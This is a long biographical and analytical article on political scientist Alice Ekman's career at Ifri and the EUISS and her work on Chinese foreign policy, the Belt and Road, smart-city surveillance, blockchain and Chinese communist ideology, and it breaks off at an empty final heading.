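# Alice Ekman's career and writings on China

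## Education, Sciences Po and the years at Ifri, to 2019

Alice Ekman is a French political scientist who studies Chinese foreign policy. She is Research Director of the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU agency that analyses foreign and security policy, according to its *Analyst Team* page in 2026. Through most of the 2010s she wrote for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), an independent think tank in Paris that Thierry de Montbrial founded in 1979.

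While at Ifri, Ekman sat on the EU committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific (CSCAP), a network of research institutes that discusses regional security. She later coordinated the committee. EUISS's *Alice Ekman* lists among her duties at EUISS running Track 1.5 dialogues with Asian partners, meetings where officials and outside experts talk informally.

### Training and posts

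Ifri's *Alice Ekman* gives the fullest account of Ekman's education. She took a BA in politics, philosophy and economics at the University of Kent, a graduate degree in political science at Sciences Po Lille and a Chinese-language diploma at Lille III University. Her master's at the London School of Economics combined international relations, economics and anthropology, with a focus on China. Her doctorate, from the Asia programme of the Center for International Studies and Research at Sciences Po in Paris, was on China's contemporary practice of diplomacy. Ifri gives neither a title nor a year for the thesis.

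At undated points before or between these stages, she was a research officer at the French embassy in China and a consultant in a Paris strategy firm. She was also a visiting scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at National Taiwan Normal University in Taipei. Both stays were over by November 2015, when China Daily's *Alice Ekman* (2015) listed them as past. Her stay at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul was probably later, since China Daily leaves it out and later biographies introduce it with "more recently". A visit around 2016 would fit, because in May of that year she published a short EUISS paper on how South Korea viewed China's rise. It was one of four papers she wrote for the EUISS that year, according to European Sources Online's *Ekman, Alice*. A biography from the Asan Institute says she organised "Hanok hikes", informal foreign policy gatherings in the mountains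 around Seoul.

The date she joined Ifri is less certain. Ifri's *Alice Ekman* lists publications going back to July 2011, so she was writing for the institute by then. It is also unclear when she became head of China research. A speaker page from a Moroccan think tank, OCP Policy Center's *Alice Ekman, Chercheur associé, Centre Asie, Ifri* (2015), is dated February 2015 and calls her an associate researcher in the heading but Head of China Research in the text. Nine months later, China Daily still called her a "Research Fellow". The text of the Moroccan page also mentions the Seoul visit, so someone may well have updated it after the event. The first secure date is December 2016, when Ifri's notice for Ekman's *New Chinese Activism in the Mediterranean* (2016) gave her both titles. Since she could hold both, she may have become head somewhat earlier.

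She taught at Sciences Po alongside her research, and her title there also varies by language. In English, Ifri and China Daily call her an "associate professor". In French, Ifri's *Alice Ekman* calls her *chargée de cours*, which ordinarily means someone who teaches particular courses and does not hold a permanent chair. The French title is probably more accurate. The Asan Institute says only that she "teaches" there. Nonfiction's *Alice Ekman*, a biography from her EUISS period, says she taught there for ten years, which puts the start around 2010 or a few years after.

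### Early papers and *La Chine dans le monde*

For a December 2012 paper on the ambiguities in Chinese foreign policy, Ekman interviewed diplomats posted in Beijing and took the practitioner's point of view. In 2015 she argued that most of China's middle class is politically conservative, largely because of its ties to the Communist Party and the civil service, and so threatens the political order less than outsiders often expect.

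In her article *Les think tanks chinois*, Ekman (2017) found that the number of Chinese think tanks had grown substantially since Xi Jinping came to power. The authorities wanted them to collect foreign analysis and promote official concepts abroad, but also placed their researchers under tighter political control. Those researchers are among her main informants, so the finding affects how to read everything else she wrote in these years. What they tell a French visitor is good evidence of the line Beijing wants foreigners to hear, but weaker evidence of what the leadership privately intends.

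In 2018 Ekman edited *La Chine dans le monde*, a 265-page book in which eight French-speaking specialists cover China's diplomacy, economy and security interests. According to the *Note de lecture de l'ouvrage La Chine dans le monde* by Petitjean, director of the Fondation Res Publica, Ekman wrote the introduction and a chapter on the Asia-Pacific. Françoise Nicolas, an economist at Ifri, wrote on development, and Jean-Pierre Cabestan wrote on Xi's diplomatic activism.

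In the introduction, Ekman names five recent changes: China wants to be at the forefront of restructuring global governance, invests in multilateral bodies, promotes an alternative to the development model of the liberal democracies, spreads its own technical standards and norms, and promotes a "post-Western" view of the world. All five contribute to the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of infrastructure, trade, technology and institutional projects abroad that Xi launched in 2013. Nicolas finds that domestic economic worries are clearly behind the Initiative. Ekman points out that neither slower growth nor the Shanghai stock market crisis of 2015 led Beijing to scale back its ambitions. This suggests that economics is not the whole motive, although a slowdown can also be a reason to look for markets abroad.

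In her Asia-Pacific chapter, Ekman argues that Xi continued his predecessor Hu Jintao's policy of tying China's provinces into the regional economy and sped it up, with trade corridors in nearly every direction. She calls the result a regional strategy that forms slowly.

### A sea without a strategy

In her sole-authored study *China in the Mediterranean*, Ekman (2018) concluded that Beijing did not have a strategy for the region, at least not yet. Chinese officials rarely use the word "Mediterranean". Their institutions divide the area into southern Europe and northern Africa, no task force covers both, and the Maghreb falls under the forums that China already runs with African and Arab states. She found something closer to a routine, in which the central government sets priorities and the bureaucracy applies them to as many regions as it can.

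In February 2013 Beijing held a forum in Rome for officials from the agriculture ministries of Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus and Malta, and in November 2015 it invited the same six countries to another in Xiamen on maritime cooperation. The topic hardly seemed to matter. One researcher at a think tank affiliated with the Chinese foreign ministry told Ekman that foreign policy is international meetings, "that's it!" Ekman attributes France's absence to Beijing's practice of dealing with major powers one at a time and grouping the countries it considers small. Chinese officials only partly confirmed this. By 2017 Italy and Spain had refused to join any formal mechanism, and Chinese diplomats were turning to looser meetings with companies, ports and universities.

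Ekman drew on 30 interviews with Chinese Party officials, diplomats and researchers, and 20 with French, Italian, Spanish and Moroccan officials and researchers and Tunisian military personnel. She also had about a dozen informal conversations with officials from the Maghreb. This is strong evidence for a claim about how a bureaucracy divides its work, because the informants do that work and have little reason to hide the arrangement.

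China had a physical presence in the Mediterranean even without a strategy for the region. Chinese companies were investing in about a dozen ports, most prominently Piraeus in Greece. Huawei Marine Networks, still a minor player in the region's submarine cables, had linked Tunisia to Italy and Libya to Greece. The Chinese navy held its first exercise in Mediterranean waters in May 2015, jointly with Russia. It also had a practical reason to be nearby, because in 2011 China had to evacuate more than 35,000 of its nationals from Libya, most of them through Greece.

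Ekman thought Beijing would probably consider a naval base in the region eventually. She also thought that countries with a lot of Chinese investment could become more inclined to support Chinese positions, for example on the South China Sea.

### Political values in Europe

That second forecast was partly tested within the year. Ekman edited *Political values in Europe-China relations* (2018), a report by a network of European think tanks, with Rühlig, Jerdén and three others. It covers 16 EU member states, Norway and the EU itself, and assesses how far each raises democracy, human rights and the rule of law with China. The editors wrote the introduction together and sorted the countries into four patterns.

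| Pattern | Countries |
|---|---|
| Active and vocal | Germany, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Active and discreet | Belgium, Denmark, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Passive | Czech Republic, Latvia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Spain |
| Passive and potentially counteractive | Greece, Hungary, Italy |

"Counteractive" here means that a government occasionally opposes joint EU action. Greece and Italy, two of the port countries from the Mediterranean study, are in that group, which appears to support Ekman's forecast. But Rühlig and colleagues found that the share of Chinese investment made no major difference to a government's behaviour. Investment in strategic sectors and the hope that Chinese money would fill a gap mattered more.

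The sorting involves judgement. Anyone can check which governments signed a 2016 statement at the UN Human Rights Council or a 2017 letter on China's treatment of lawyers, but quiet diplomacy is harder to trace. Where public data was lacking, the editors relied on the country authors' knowledge.

Ekman alone wrote the chapter on France, using speeches and 2018 interviews with French diplomats and business people. Its subtitle announces the start of a policy shift under Emmanuel Macron, but in the text she concedes that a clear shift had not yet happened and writes that a more assertive position "could emerge". Macron spoke more openly than his predecessors about universal values and authoritarian influence. French officials had also grown more aware of tighter political control in China, which had affected France directly. The Chinese authorities blocked the newspaper *Le Monde* for most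 of 2018, and in February 2017 Chinese police repatriated a Party official from France without first telling the French government. Yet Paris still regarded public criticism as counterproductive and raised cases in private.

### The Belt and Road study

Ekman directed the largest project of her Ifri years. It appeared in French in October 2018 as *La France face aux nouvelles routes de la soie chinoises*, by Ekman, Nicolas and colleagues, and Ifri published a translated and updated version, *China's Belt & Road and the World*, in 2019. In the French original, Nicolas analysed the financing and, with Sophie Boisseau du Rocher, Southeast Asia. John Seaman covered technical standards and the United States, Céline Pajon Japan, Isabelle Saint-Mézard India, and Tatiana Kastouéva-Jean Russia.

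The team was more interested in the method behind the Belt and Road projects than in individual railways and ports. Beijing announced the concept in autumn 2013, spent 2014 brainstorming about its content and published an action plan only in March 2015. State media spoke of about 60 countries in 2015, and Xi of more than 100 countries and international organisations by January 2017, but the authorities published no full list. Under pressure to show results, some Chinese institutions put the Belt and Road label on projects from before 2013, which makes the official figure of 75 new economic zones abroad hard to verify.

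Ekman and colleagues also argue that technical norms, arbitration courts, and cooperation between police forces or customs services matter as much as physical projects. This may be the most useful part of the study, since a count of ports and railways would miss it. But if every country and every sector can belong to the Initiative, it is hard to say what would count as its failure.

For evidence the team used official Chinese publications, fieldwork in Asia and Europe, and five brainstorming sessions in Paris with ministries, companies and local authorities. Members of the French strategic research council that funded the project took part in the sessions. The core of the study is a set of three scenarios that look ahead to about 2035:

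1. The Initiative succeeds and its form of globalisation gradually becomes the reference.
2. It grows but meets resistance, and two poles form around China and the United States, each with its own infrastructure, standards and institutions.
3. It expands at first and then runs out of steam, through debt, losses, official fatigue and slower Chinese growth.

With many reservations, the team thought the second scenario might be the most likely. It requires China and the United States to become less dependent on each other economically, which the trade war of 2018 made easier to imagine. The team did not expect a repeat of the Cold War, because China would keep courting American allies and the line between the camps would keep moving. Part of the case for this middle scenario is that partial success fits both the strengths and the weaknesses visible in the Initiative.

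Some of the scenario's details are less convincing. It has Hungary, Poland and Greece explicitly supporting China's economic and political model from 2018. Two months later, Rühlig and colleagues classed Poland as passive but supportive of EU policy. They also found that the public and much of the elite in every country they studied held largely negative views of China's political system.

The team advised French and European officials to stop using the phrase "Belt and Road Initiative" and name the specific project under discussion, because the label's meaning keeps changing and can cause misunderstandings. It also wanted them to watch the initiative's digital and policing aspects, including smart cities, the subject Ekman took up next.

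### Partnerships in place of alliances

In March 2019 Ekman applied the idea of two blurred camps to security in *China's 'new type of security partnership' in Asia and beyond*, a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid. Ekman (2019) argues that China wants to move Asia, and eventually the world, away from a security order based on American alliances, but does not plan to build rival alliances. Chinese officials told her that alliances are too binding. Most of those she asked said China has no allies today; some mentioned the treaty with North Korea but stressed how old it is.

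The alternative is a loose network. Beijing puts money and effort into regional bodies where it has influence, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and builds links between them. It also trains foreign police and customs officers and hosts an annual security conference, the Xiangshan Forum. Xi calls the countries that take part China's "circle of friends", which is open to allies of the United States too. Ekman predicts that the result will be a "blurred polarisation" in which some states cooperate with both sides and become steadily more ambiguous, an outcome that suits China and troubles Washington.

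The paper is convincing on China's stated aims. Ekman quotes official speeches, and she heard the same message herself at conferences in Beijing and Singapore between 2016 and 2018. Ford's *Network Power* (2020), a study for the Brookings Institution, also describes a Chinese effort to alter Asia's security architecture and dates its first signal to a 2014 speech by Xi. The paper is less convincing on how much support China had won. Ekman points to the defence ministers and deputy ministers who came to the 2018 Xiangshan Forum from countries as different as Serbia, Nigeria and Vietnam. But attending a conference commits a government to very little, and Ekman herself says some delegates were grateful mainly for the speaking time. She granted that a post-alliance order looked unrealistic in 2019 and described it as a project for the coming decades.

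Six months after the paper came out, in September 2019, she left Ifri for the EUISS.

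## The move to the EUISS and the studies of Chinese smart cities, 2019 to 2021

At the EUISS, Ekman became the Senior Analyst in charge of Asia. The post covers foreign policy and security across the region, including the Korean Peninsula, Japan, India and the ASEAN countries, so China was now only part of her job. Eva Pejsova had held the portfolio until August 2019, according to European Leadership Network's *Dr Eva Pejsova*. Ifri had already listed Ekman as a Senior Associate Fellow of the EUISS while she was still running Ifri's China research.

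*China's Smart Cities* (Ekman 2019), her first big study after she moved to the EUISS, presents research she did at Ifri as part of the institute's partnership with Capgemini, a consultancy that also sells technology services. Ifri published the study in December. A few details date from October and November, so she must have updated the text after she left. Capgemini has a commercial interest in the subject, but Ekman takes sole responsibility for the opinions and recommends no supplier.

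A smart city runs its services on sensors, networks and data. Ekman examined whether such cities could become an area of competition between states, while most earlier studies were about whether they save energy or help the police.

### Safe cities

Beijing made smart cities a national priority in 2012. Officials first called them "safe cities" and later "smart" or "smart-safe" cities, but Ekman found that most pilot projects still put security first. The telecommunications manufacturer Huawei markets "safe city" systems, and the arms maker Norinco has added a "Safe and Smart City" to its products. The central government chooses the pilot cities. The housing ministry issued a list in 2013 that local governments had to follow, whereas in France mayors start such schemes themselves, as in Nice.

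The finding depends partly on how broadly one defines "security", though, since the category here includes traffic accidents and fires as well as crime and "social stability". Alibaba's City Brain, a platform that manages a city's data centrally, began in Hangzhou in 2016 as a traffic system. Wu (2023) reports in *Smart Cities Deep Dive* that after its launch Hangzhou dropped from fifth to fifty-seventh among China's most congested cities.

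Ekman has stronger evidence about who receives the data. In 2019 the news site TechCrunch reported on a Chinese facial recognition database that anyone could read online. Its cameras compared faces with a police watchlist, recorded whether people were smiling or wearing sunglasses, and labelled them as Han Chinese or Uyghur. The records were detailed enough to reconstruct where a person had gone and for how long. Another company's system let residents through the gates of their housing compound faster and passed their photographs to the police. Since 2017, the National Intelligence Law has obliged companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies on request.

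In Toronto, by contrast, public objections forced Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, to offer guarantees about how it would use residents' data. French law at the time ruled out facial recognition in smart cities.

The study's figures describe 2018 and 2019, and several come from organisations with a reason to prefer large numbers. The state news agency Xinhua counted more than 500 smart city pilots "ready or under construction" in January 2019. A Chinese research academy counted 542 pilots by 2016, but estimated that closer to 400 cities had something concrete in place in 2018. For Europe, Ekman uses the consultancy Deloitte's count of 90. MERICS's *Unpacking China's digital governance ambitions* (2022) also traces the figure of 500 to state media, so it does not independently confirm the figure. The estimate of about 200 million surveillance cameras in mid-2018, four times the American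 total, comes from the *New York Times*.

Ekman calls the official figures for smart cities difficult to verify, though she has no doubt that the government invested on a massive scale. She is also sceptical about how well the surveillance works. Camera coverage was uneven, and bureaucratic obstacles hindered a uniform national network. A police app for monitoring the population of Xinjiang needed a lot of manual input from officers. Xiong'an, which official media called "a model city in the history of human development", was still at a very early stage of construction. Most smart cities worldwide were pilots, she writes, and announcements far outnumbered finished projects. The study's subtitle, *The New Geopolitical Battleground*, gives little sense of this caution. The French subtitle is more tentative, a question about whether the Chinese smart city is a new sphere of influence.

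### How a city becomes a customer

Ekman's case for China as an exporter of smart cities starts with its companies, which were already strong in AI cameras, data analysis and 5G. The Chinese state can coordinate these companies, private and public, to offer a foreign city a single package whose parts work together. The buyer is often a local government with little capacity to judge the offer's security.

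Once the city has bought its first system, every later service has to work with it, so the city will probably go back to the same supplier or choose a compatible one from the same country. Chinese-built ports and railways nearby can make this more likely, as in Djibouti.

This is plausible, but Ekman offers no case of a city that wanted to change supplier but could not. Weber (2023), in *China's smart cities and the future of geopolitics*, is less worried about lock-in. In the version on the website of DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that local authorities unhappy with Chinese equipment can replace it with a non-Chinese equivalent. He worries more that most countries cannot properly secure such complex systems, whoever supplies them. Replacing a camera is presumably much easier than replacing the platform that analyses its pictures, so Ekman's argument may hold for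 only some parts of a smart city.

Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, neighbours in Central Asia, responded differently to Huawei. In April 2019 Uzbekistan signed a $1 billion deal with the company to extend its surveillance. Kyrgyzstan had turned down Huawei's $60 million "safe cities" project in March 2018, and that September it chose a Russian firm, Vega, for a traffic monitoring system. Ekman takes both cases from a single article in *The Diplomat*. She uses the Kyrgyz decision to show that Huawei did not cover the whole region, but it also complicates her larger forecast, because Kyrgyzstan rejected the Chinese offer without turning to an American one. If the first supplier really gains an advantage, Russia gained it there.

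Ekman cites an estimate that the number of countries using Huawei's smart city technology rose from 20 to 40 between 2014 and 2017. The analyst who made the estimate used figures from Huawei's website, and Ekman relies on the same site for much of what she writes about Kenya, Zambia and Saudi Arabia. Huawei had supplied the police in Nairobi with a video surveillance system since 2014, and had helped the Saudi interior ministry police the annual pilgrimage to Mecca since 2016. Although a supplier's list of customers is reasonable evidence that contracts exist, it doesn't reliably show whether the equipment works as promised. Weber notes that people still dispute whether the Kenyan system reduced crime.

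Other counts are also evidence of a real export drive, although they measure different things. MERICS cites a US congressional commission's count of 398 cases of Chinese firms exporting smart city technology. The number of Chinese exhibitors at the smart city fair in Barcelona rose from one in 2013 to 48 in 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China sets sights on Europe for its burgeoning smart city industry* (2019).

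Ekman names Valletta, Monaco and Duisburg as exceptions among European cities, most of which had not involved Huawei. She described a small, incomplete camera network in Belgrade, where Huawei's plan grew into a project for 1,000 cameras that recognise faces and number plates. Hertie School's *Exporting Chinese Surveillance Technology* (2023) reports a public backlash against the project, but no sign by then that the authorities were misusing the cameras.

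### Technological decoupling

The second half of the study is about technological decoupling, the separation of Chinese and American technology into systems that no longer depend on each other or work together. Ekman thought it had begun with 5G. The US government treated Huawei as a security threat, kept its 5G equipment out of the United States and urged allies to do the same. Huawei also faced losing Google's services on its phones, a loss that would make the phones much less attractive outside China, so it started work on its own operating system, Harmony.

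The restrictions then spread to the components of a smart city. By the end of October 2019, more than 200 Chinese companies and organisations were on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to those listed. They included the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, the facial recognition company Megvii and the supercomputer maker Sugon. US federal agencies also had to remove Chinese-made cameras from their buildings.

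In the short term, Ekman expected the restrictions to put Skynet, China's national camera network, behind its plan for about 300 million cameras by 2020. Skynet still used American and European components, and the Netherlands had stopped licensing the export of one of them. In the long term, she argued, the restrictions would push Chinese firms to spend more on research and find other suppliers, with help from the state. Megvii raised $460 million in May 2019 from a group of investors that included a state-backed fund.

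If the firms succeeded, China could offer a smart city package with no American parts. Ekman thought the likely result was two types of smart city, one from the United States and its allies and the other from China and its partners, with different networks, standards and ideas of how to govern a city. This is close to the two-pole scenario in the Belt and Road study she had directed at Ifri.

She did consider evidence against a clean split. In 2017 the Chinese cloud company Inspur had formed an alliance with IBM, Cisco and Ericsson to build smart cities along the Belt and Road, though she doubted there would be another like it. EU governments disagreed about Huawei, and the EU's data protection rules already obliged any foreign supplier to adapt its product. American companies were mostly building smart cities at home. AT&T had an agreement with Mexico City, but Ekman found fewer such cases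 than Chinese ones, so for many cities in Africa or Central Asia an American supplier may have been mostly a theoretical option.

### The pandemic and the training courses

At the EUISS, Ekman returned to the subject in May 2020 with a brief, *Towards urban decoupling?*, which she wrote with Cristina de Esperanza Picardo, a trainee on the institute's Asia team. According to the EUISS page *Cristina de Esperanza Picardo*, the two argued that Covid-19 was significantly speeding up the growth of China's expertise in smart cities, and that China had become more active in promoting, donating and exporting the technology. That August, Ekman discussed the subject in *What's Driving China's Smart City Development*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS.

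Ekman (2020) gave her fullest account of the pandemic's effects in *Les smart cities*, published in the French journal *Politique étrangère*. She observed that the emergency gave Chinese authorities a reason to test existing tools in more cities and to press private companies harder for personal data. Some companies had been trying to resist that pressure. Local and central authorities at first ran several overlapping phone apps, but gradually coordinated them. Ekman also noted that the authorities combined cameras and apps with the older method of having neighbours watch one another.

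Later events supported her concern about how officials would use these tools. According to Wu, people protesting in Zhengzhou in 2022 over frozen bank savings found that their health apps had turned from green to red, so they could no longer move freely.

Chinese companies used the pandemic to advertise abroad. Huawei gave videoconferencing equipment to the Kenyan government and Pakistan's health ministry, and Dahua gave Lebanon and Thailand cameras that measure body temperature. Ekman thought recipients might use some of this equipment more widely after the pandemic, but she did not show that any had.

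The article's most original material is on training. Ekman went through the Chinese government's official descriptions of courses for foreign officials and engineers in October 2019. One taught participants from Belt and Road countries how to build smart cities and took them to see Chinese ones. Another covered 5G, cloud computing and new standards for fibre optics, with visits to company headquarters. Beijing also offered a course on "ethnic policies" for developing countries, and officials from 36 countries had received training in guiding public opinion towards "positive energy", which Ekman reads as a euphemism for censorship and propaganda. She concluded that China increasingly teaches the political uses of its technology as well as the technical ones. The course descriptions are good evidence of what Beijing wants to teach, but not of whether participants applied it at home.

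She also raised the estimate of Huawei's smart city surveillance agreements to 73, across 52 countries. Two CSIS researchers had counted these in late 2019, again using information published by Huawei.

The weakest forecast in the article concerns the social credit system. Ekman described it as a scheme that scores individuals and companies on their behaviour, making loans easier for some and banning others from train travel. The authorities planned to extend it from provincial trials to the whole country by the end of 2020, and she thought it could become an important component of the Chinese smart city. But she relied on a newspaper explainer for how it worked, and trials in several provinces did not show that a single national score would follow. There was still no such score when the deadline passed. The national system consisted mostly of blacklists and compliance records, many of them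 about companies, while scores for individuals still came from local schemes.

### Two systems or several

By autumn 2020 decoupling had spread from equipment to software. India banned 59 Chinese apps in June, two weeks after a deadly border clash, and the United States announced sanctions against WeChat in August. The United States had also restricted Huawei's access to semiconductors in May. Ekman considered semiconductors China's most serious dependence, but she still expected Chinese companies to survive, because demand at home was strong and they could find new customers in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia to replace those they lost.

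She had earlier forecast two types of smart city, but she now expected rival groups of companies to develop "varied" models, with products and standards that would become less and less compatible.

Later evidence fits the looser version better. In 2023 Wu found that Germany and France had halted projects with Huawei, while Malaysia and Indonesia had taken them up in many cities. Wu also found that a country's reception of Chinese systems roughly followed its alignment with or against the United States. The match is only rough because neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is simply a Chinese partner.

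So the market has divided to some extent over who buys from whom. There is much less evidence for the other half of Ekman's prediction, that the systems would stop working together. If Weber is right that cities can still replace Chinese equipment with other brands, the technical split was far from complete in 2023. Some Chinese experts do have ambitions of the kind Ekman feared. Weber quotes one who hopes to link city platforms into a "world digital brain" and sees this as a chance to set global standards, as the basic protocols of the internet once did.

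### Blockchain under state control

Standards are also central to *China's blockchain and cryptocurrency ambitions*, the brief that Ekman wrote for the EUISS in July 2021. A blockchain is a shared database stored on many computers. Users sign each addition digitally, and the participants can agree on a permanent record without a central authority to vouch for it. Ekman (2021) asks why a government that censors information would promote such a technology.

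Ekman argues that Beijing changed blockchain technology. In 2018 a student at Peking University used the blockchain platform Ethereum to get around censorship and publicise an old case of sexual harassment and suicide. Months later the authorities issued rules requiring blockchain platforms to collect users' data and give officials access to it. China's state-backed Blockchain-based Service Network favours a "permissioned" design, in which the owner of a blockchain sets its rules. Ekman writes that operators of the systems Beijing promotes can reverse transactions and even shut a system down entirely, and she wonders whether the word "blockchain" still applies.

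The brief continues the smart city work. Shanghai had made blockchain part of its smart city programme in 2019 to help manage the data from its sensors, and the government had designed a blockchain-based identification system to let smart cities exchange data. Police were using blockchain to preserve evidence. Ekman also thought it might one day protect the records of the social credit system, although her main evidence was a seminar on the idea in Beijing.

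Ekman again expected the first mover to have an advantage. China led an international research group on standards for blockchain and connected devices, and it announced 3,547 blockchain patents in the first half of 2019, more than half the world's total. Patent counts are a weak measure of influence because they don't show quality or use abroad. The Service Network had more than 100 nodes in China and eight overseas. In the summary, Ekman calls China's first-mover advantage hard for competitors to overcome, but in the text she thinks the network is unlikely to have universal appeal, partly because of tensions with the United States.

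The brief also covers the digital yuan, an electronic currency that China's central bank issues and controls. Ekman argued that it would let the bank see people's transactions without asking payment companies for the data. Abroad, it might help countries under sanctions avoid the dollar. But she warned against expecting too much, because the yuan made up only about 2% of the world's foreign exchange reserves, compared with nearly 60% for the dollar, and China still restricted the movement of capital across its borders.

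That caution was justified. Four years later CSDS (2025), a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, still saw no imminent end to the dollar's dominance. Ekman was also right that Beijing would treat blockchain and cryptocurrency differently, but she underestimated the crackdown on cryptocurrency. She expected closer surveillance of the market, and China banned cryptocurrencies in 2021. It has continued to invest heavily in state-backed blockchain, according to CSIS's *China's Blockchain Playbook*.

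Ekman advised the EU to adopt its own definition of blockchain, perhaps one that excludes centrally controlled systems. She also wanted it to play a larger role in international standards bodies and, if it launched a digital euro, to make payments as anonymous as cash. Matsui (2025), in *Europe could win the battle for the future of digital money*, is more optimistic about Europe's position because the EU accepts both a central bank currency and private cryptocurrencies, while China and the United States each back only one. But Matsui's argument is about money, and Ekman's main criticism was that Europeans paid too little attention to how governments could use blockchain for other purposes.

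## Two books on communist ideology and a divided world, 2020 to 2022

While she was studying smart cities, Ekman also wrote two books for general readers. The first, *Rouge vif* ("bright red"), came out in February 2020 and argued that China is still communist, contrary to the common view (Ekman, 2020). In her account, the country kept its communist identity when it opened its economy in 1978 and has strengthened it since Xi Jinping came to power.

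Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religions, reviewed the book admiringly in *Bitter Winter*, an online magazine about religious freedom in China. According to Introvigne, Ekman relies mostly on speeches and texts by Xi that exist only in Chinese, some of which other China scholars had found repetitive and boring. According to the publisher's summary of the 2021 paperback of *Rouge vif*, she also drew on more than 400 interviews with Party cadres, diplomats, company representatives, researchers and students. The interviews let her compare the official line with what people in China told her, although many of them had to follow that line themselves.

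### Ten arguments that China is still communist

Ekman supports the thesis with ten facts, four of them about how the Party rules. Chinese leaders never denied that their system is communist. They usually say "socialism" because they see communism as a distant ideal and China as at an early stage on the way to it. The Party still controls political and social life through a Leninist organisation. Its members still hold self-criticism sessions, which Xi thinks the Soviet Union neglected after Stalin. The anti-corruption campaign targets weak Marxist conviction as well as bribery. The Party also manages daily life, now with tools Mao never had, such as facial recognition.

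The economic argument is that the Party has expanded its role in business, for example by setting up Party cells inside private companies and the Chinese branches of foreign ones. Introvigne goes further, writing that "all statistics" show a constantly shrinking private sector. Ekman is more careful. At a Fondation Res Publica colloquium in November 2020, she spoke of more Party cells, more planning and state-owned companies that remained very strong. A private company can keep growing under such control. Alibaba was still private when the authorities suspended the stock market launch of its finance affiliate the same month.

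Xi wants journalists to "love the Party, protect the Party, and serve the Party". Universities had to help recruit 10.5 million volunteers, whom Introvigne calls trolls, to "civilize the Internet". The Party tells artists to avoid styles it does not find useful. Communist and Maoist symbols still appear in songs, architecture and sport.

The last two facts are about education and religion. Students spend more time on Marxism-Leninism and on Xi's own thought, and academics who criticise the Party lose their jobs. Xi describes Party members as "inflexible Marxist atheists" and Marxism as a faith that is incompatible with any other. Introvigne studies new religious movements, and his interests are easiest to notice here. The description of communism as a "millenarian kingdom" is his, and the claim that Xi considers Marx's predictions infallible probably is too.

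Ekman's forecasts have mostly held up. She expected Xi's policies to become tougher and the pressure on Hong Kong and Taiwan to grow, and Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong four months after the book came out. At the colloquium she also correctly predicted that Xi would stay in power beyond 2022 and that American sanctions would not weaken under Joe Biden. But someone who thought the Party wanted only to stay in power could have made the same forecasts, so their accuracy doesn't show that the leaders believe in Marxism.

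### Communism, nationalism and empire

On 11 December 2019, two months before *Rouge vif* appeared, Ekman defended its main idea before the defence committee of the French National Assembly. At the same session, the committee heard two colleagues who explained Chinese power differently (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2019).

Ekman told the deputies that Xi refers to Marx and Mao so often in speeches inside the Party that it "cannot be only cynicism". She agreed that China defends its interests abroad pragmatically, but said it does so within a Marxist framework, because the people who make the final decisions trained at the Party's own school and the Party has more power than the ministries.

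Antoine Bondaz, of the Paris think tank Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, put more weight on the Party's survival. He said that China was still spending more on internal security than on defence, and that the leadership worried most about threats at home. He cited a January 2018 speech in which Xi pointed out that the Soviet Communist Party took power with 200,000 members and collapsed with 20 million. Xi concluded that the Party must stay united. Bondaz also noted that Chinese nationalists were already talking about national renewal in the 1910s and 1920s, so the idea is not specifically communist.

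This is a problem for Ekman because the same idea had been central to her own work. In an earlier essay for Ifri, she wrote that the Party's determination to promote the "great renewal of the Chinese nation" might be what distinguished China from other emerging countries.

Bondaz and Ekman also disagreed about what China exports. Ekman listed the promotion of an economic and political model among Xi's five main ambitions, and pointed to China's training courses for foreign officials. Bondaz replied that no other country could copy a system built on a party of 90 million members and on China's own history. He thought China was exporting ways to control a population. The training courses and surveillance equipment are consistent with both views, and a foreign government can use the equipment without adopting the ideology.

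Emmanuel Dubois de Prisque, of the Institut Thomas More, looked much further back, to imperial China, where the emperor was a religious figure whose rituals gave order to the whole world. He argued that the Party has inherited this role and claims to embody the common interest and the direction of history. That would help explain why Beijing treats its ownership of Taiwan as an article of faith and calls the territory "sacred" in its constitution.

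The historian Yves Chevrier rejects this kind of explanation. In the interview *Politics and History*, he describes the Chinese regime as neither democratic nor totalitarian, and attributes it to political changes since the end of the Empire and of Mao's rule. His emphasis on change also fits poorly with Ekman's *Rouge vif*, which stresses what has stayed the same since Mao.

Nationalism is probably the most common rival interpretation. A 2024 paper for IRIS, a French think tank, argues that Party ideologues use history to feed the nationalism of a conquering China. According to Introvigne, Ekman answers that Xi does talk about China's ancient culture but interprets it through Marxism. At the hearing, she answered a similar objection more simply, saying that ideology and interest do not exclude each other. That is reasonable, but it makes her thesis less distinctive. If Xi is both a Marxist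 and a nationalist, the useful question is which prevails when the two conflict.

Vietnam is one such case, and nationalism seems to outweigh ideology there. Communist parties govern both China and Vietnam, yet Ekman conceded that tensions between the two countries remained strong because of the South China Sea. Russia, China's closest partner, is not communist. Ekman later gave Russia and China's resentment of the West as their first motive for working together, in an essay for Lire la Société's *Prix du Livre de Géopolitique 2023* (2023). IRIS gives the same motive but calls the relationship an alliance of circumstance, while Ekman thinks it goes deeper.

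Others see China as essentially capitalist. In *Inside the neo-Maoist movement in China*, *The Economist* asks how a party that calls itself communist can rule a country of stock markets and flamboyant billionaires. Ekman answers that Xi regards Deng Xiaoping's reforms as a detour through capitalism that was necessary to get China out of poverty, and that he believes it is time to return to socialism. Jean-Pierre Chevènement, a former French minister, compared this detour to a very long New Economic Policy when he introduced her at the Res Publica colloquium. Lenin began that policy in 1921, letting private trade return to Soviet Russia while the Party kept its monopoly on power.

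The comparison explains why a communist party might tolerate billionaires. But Lenin's policy lasted less than a decade, while China's detour through capitalism had already lasted four decades. If capitalism can be a stage on the way to socialism for that long, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Ekman has a much better case that the Party controls private business than that the Party will eventually abolish it.

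### What Party speeches can prove

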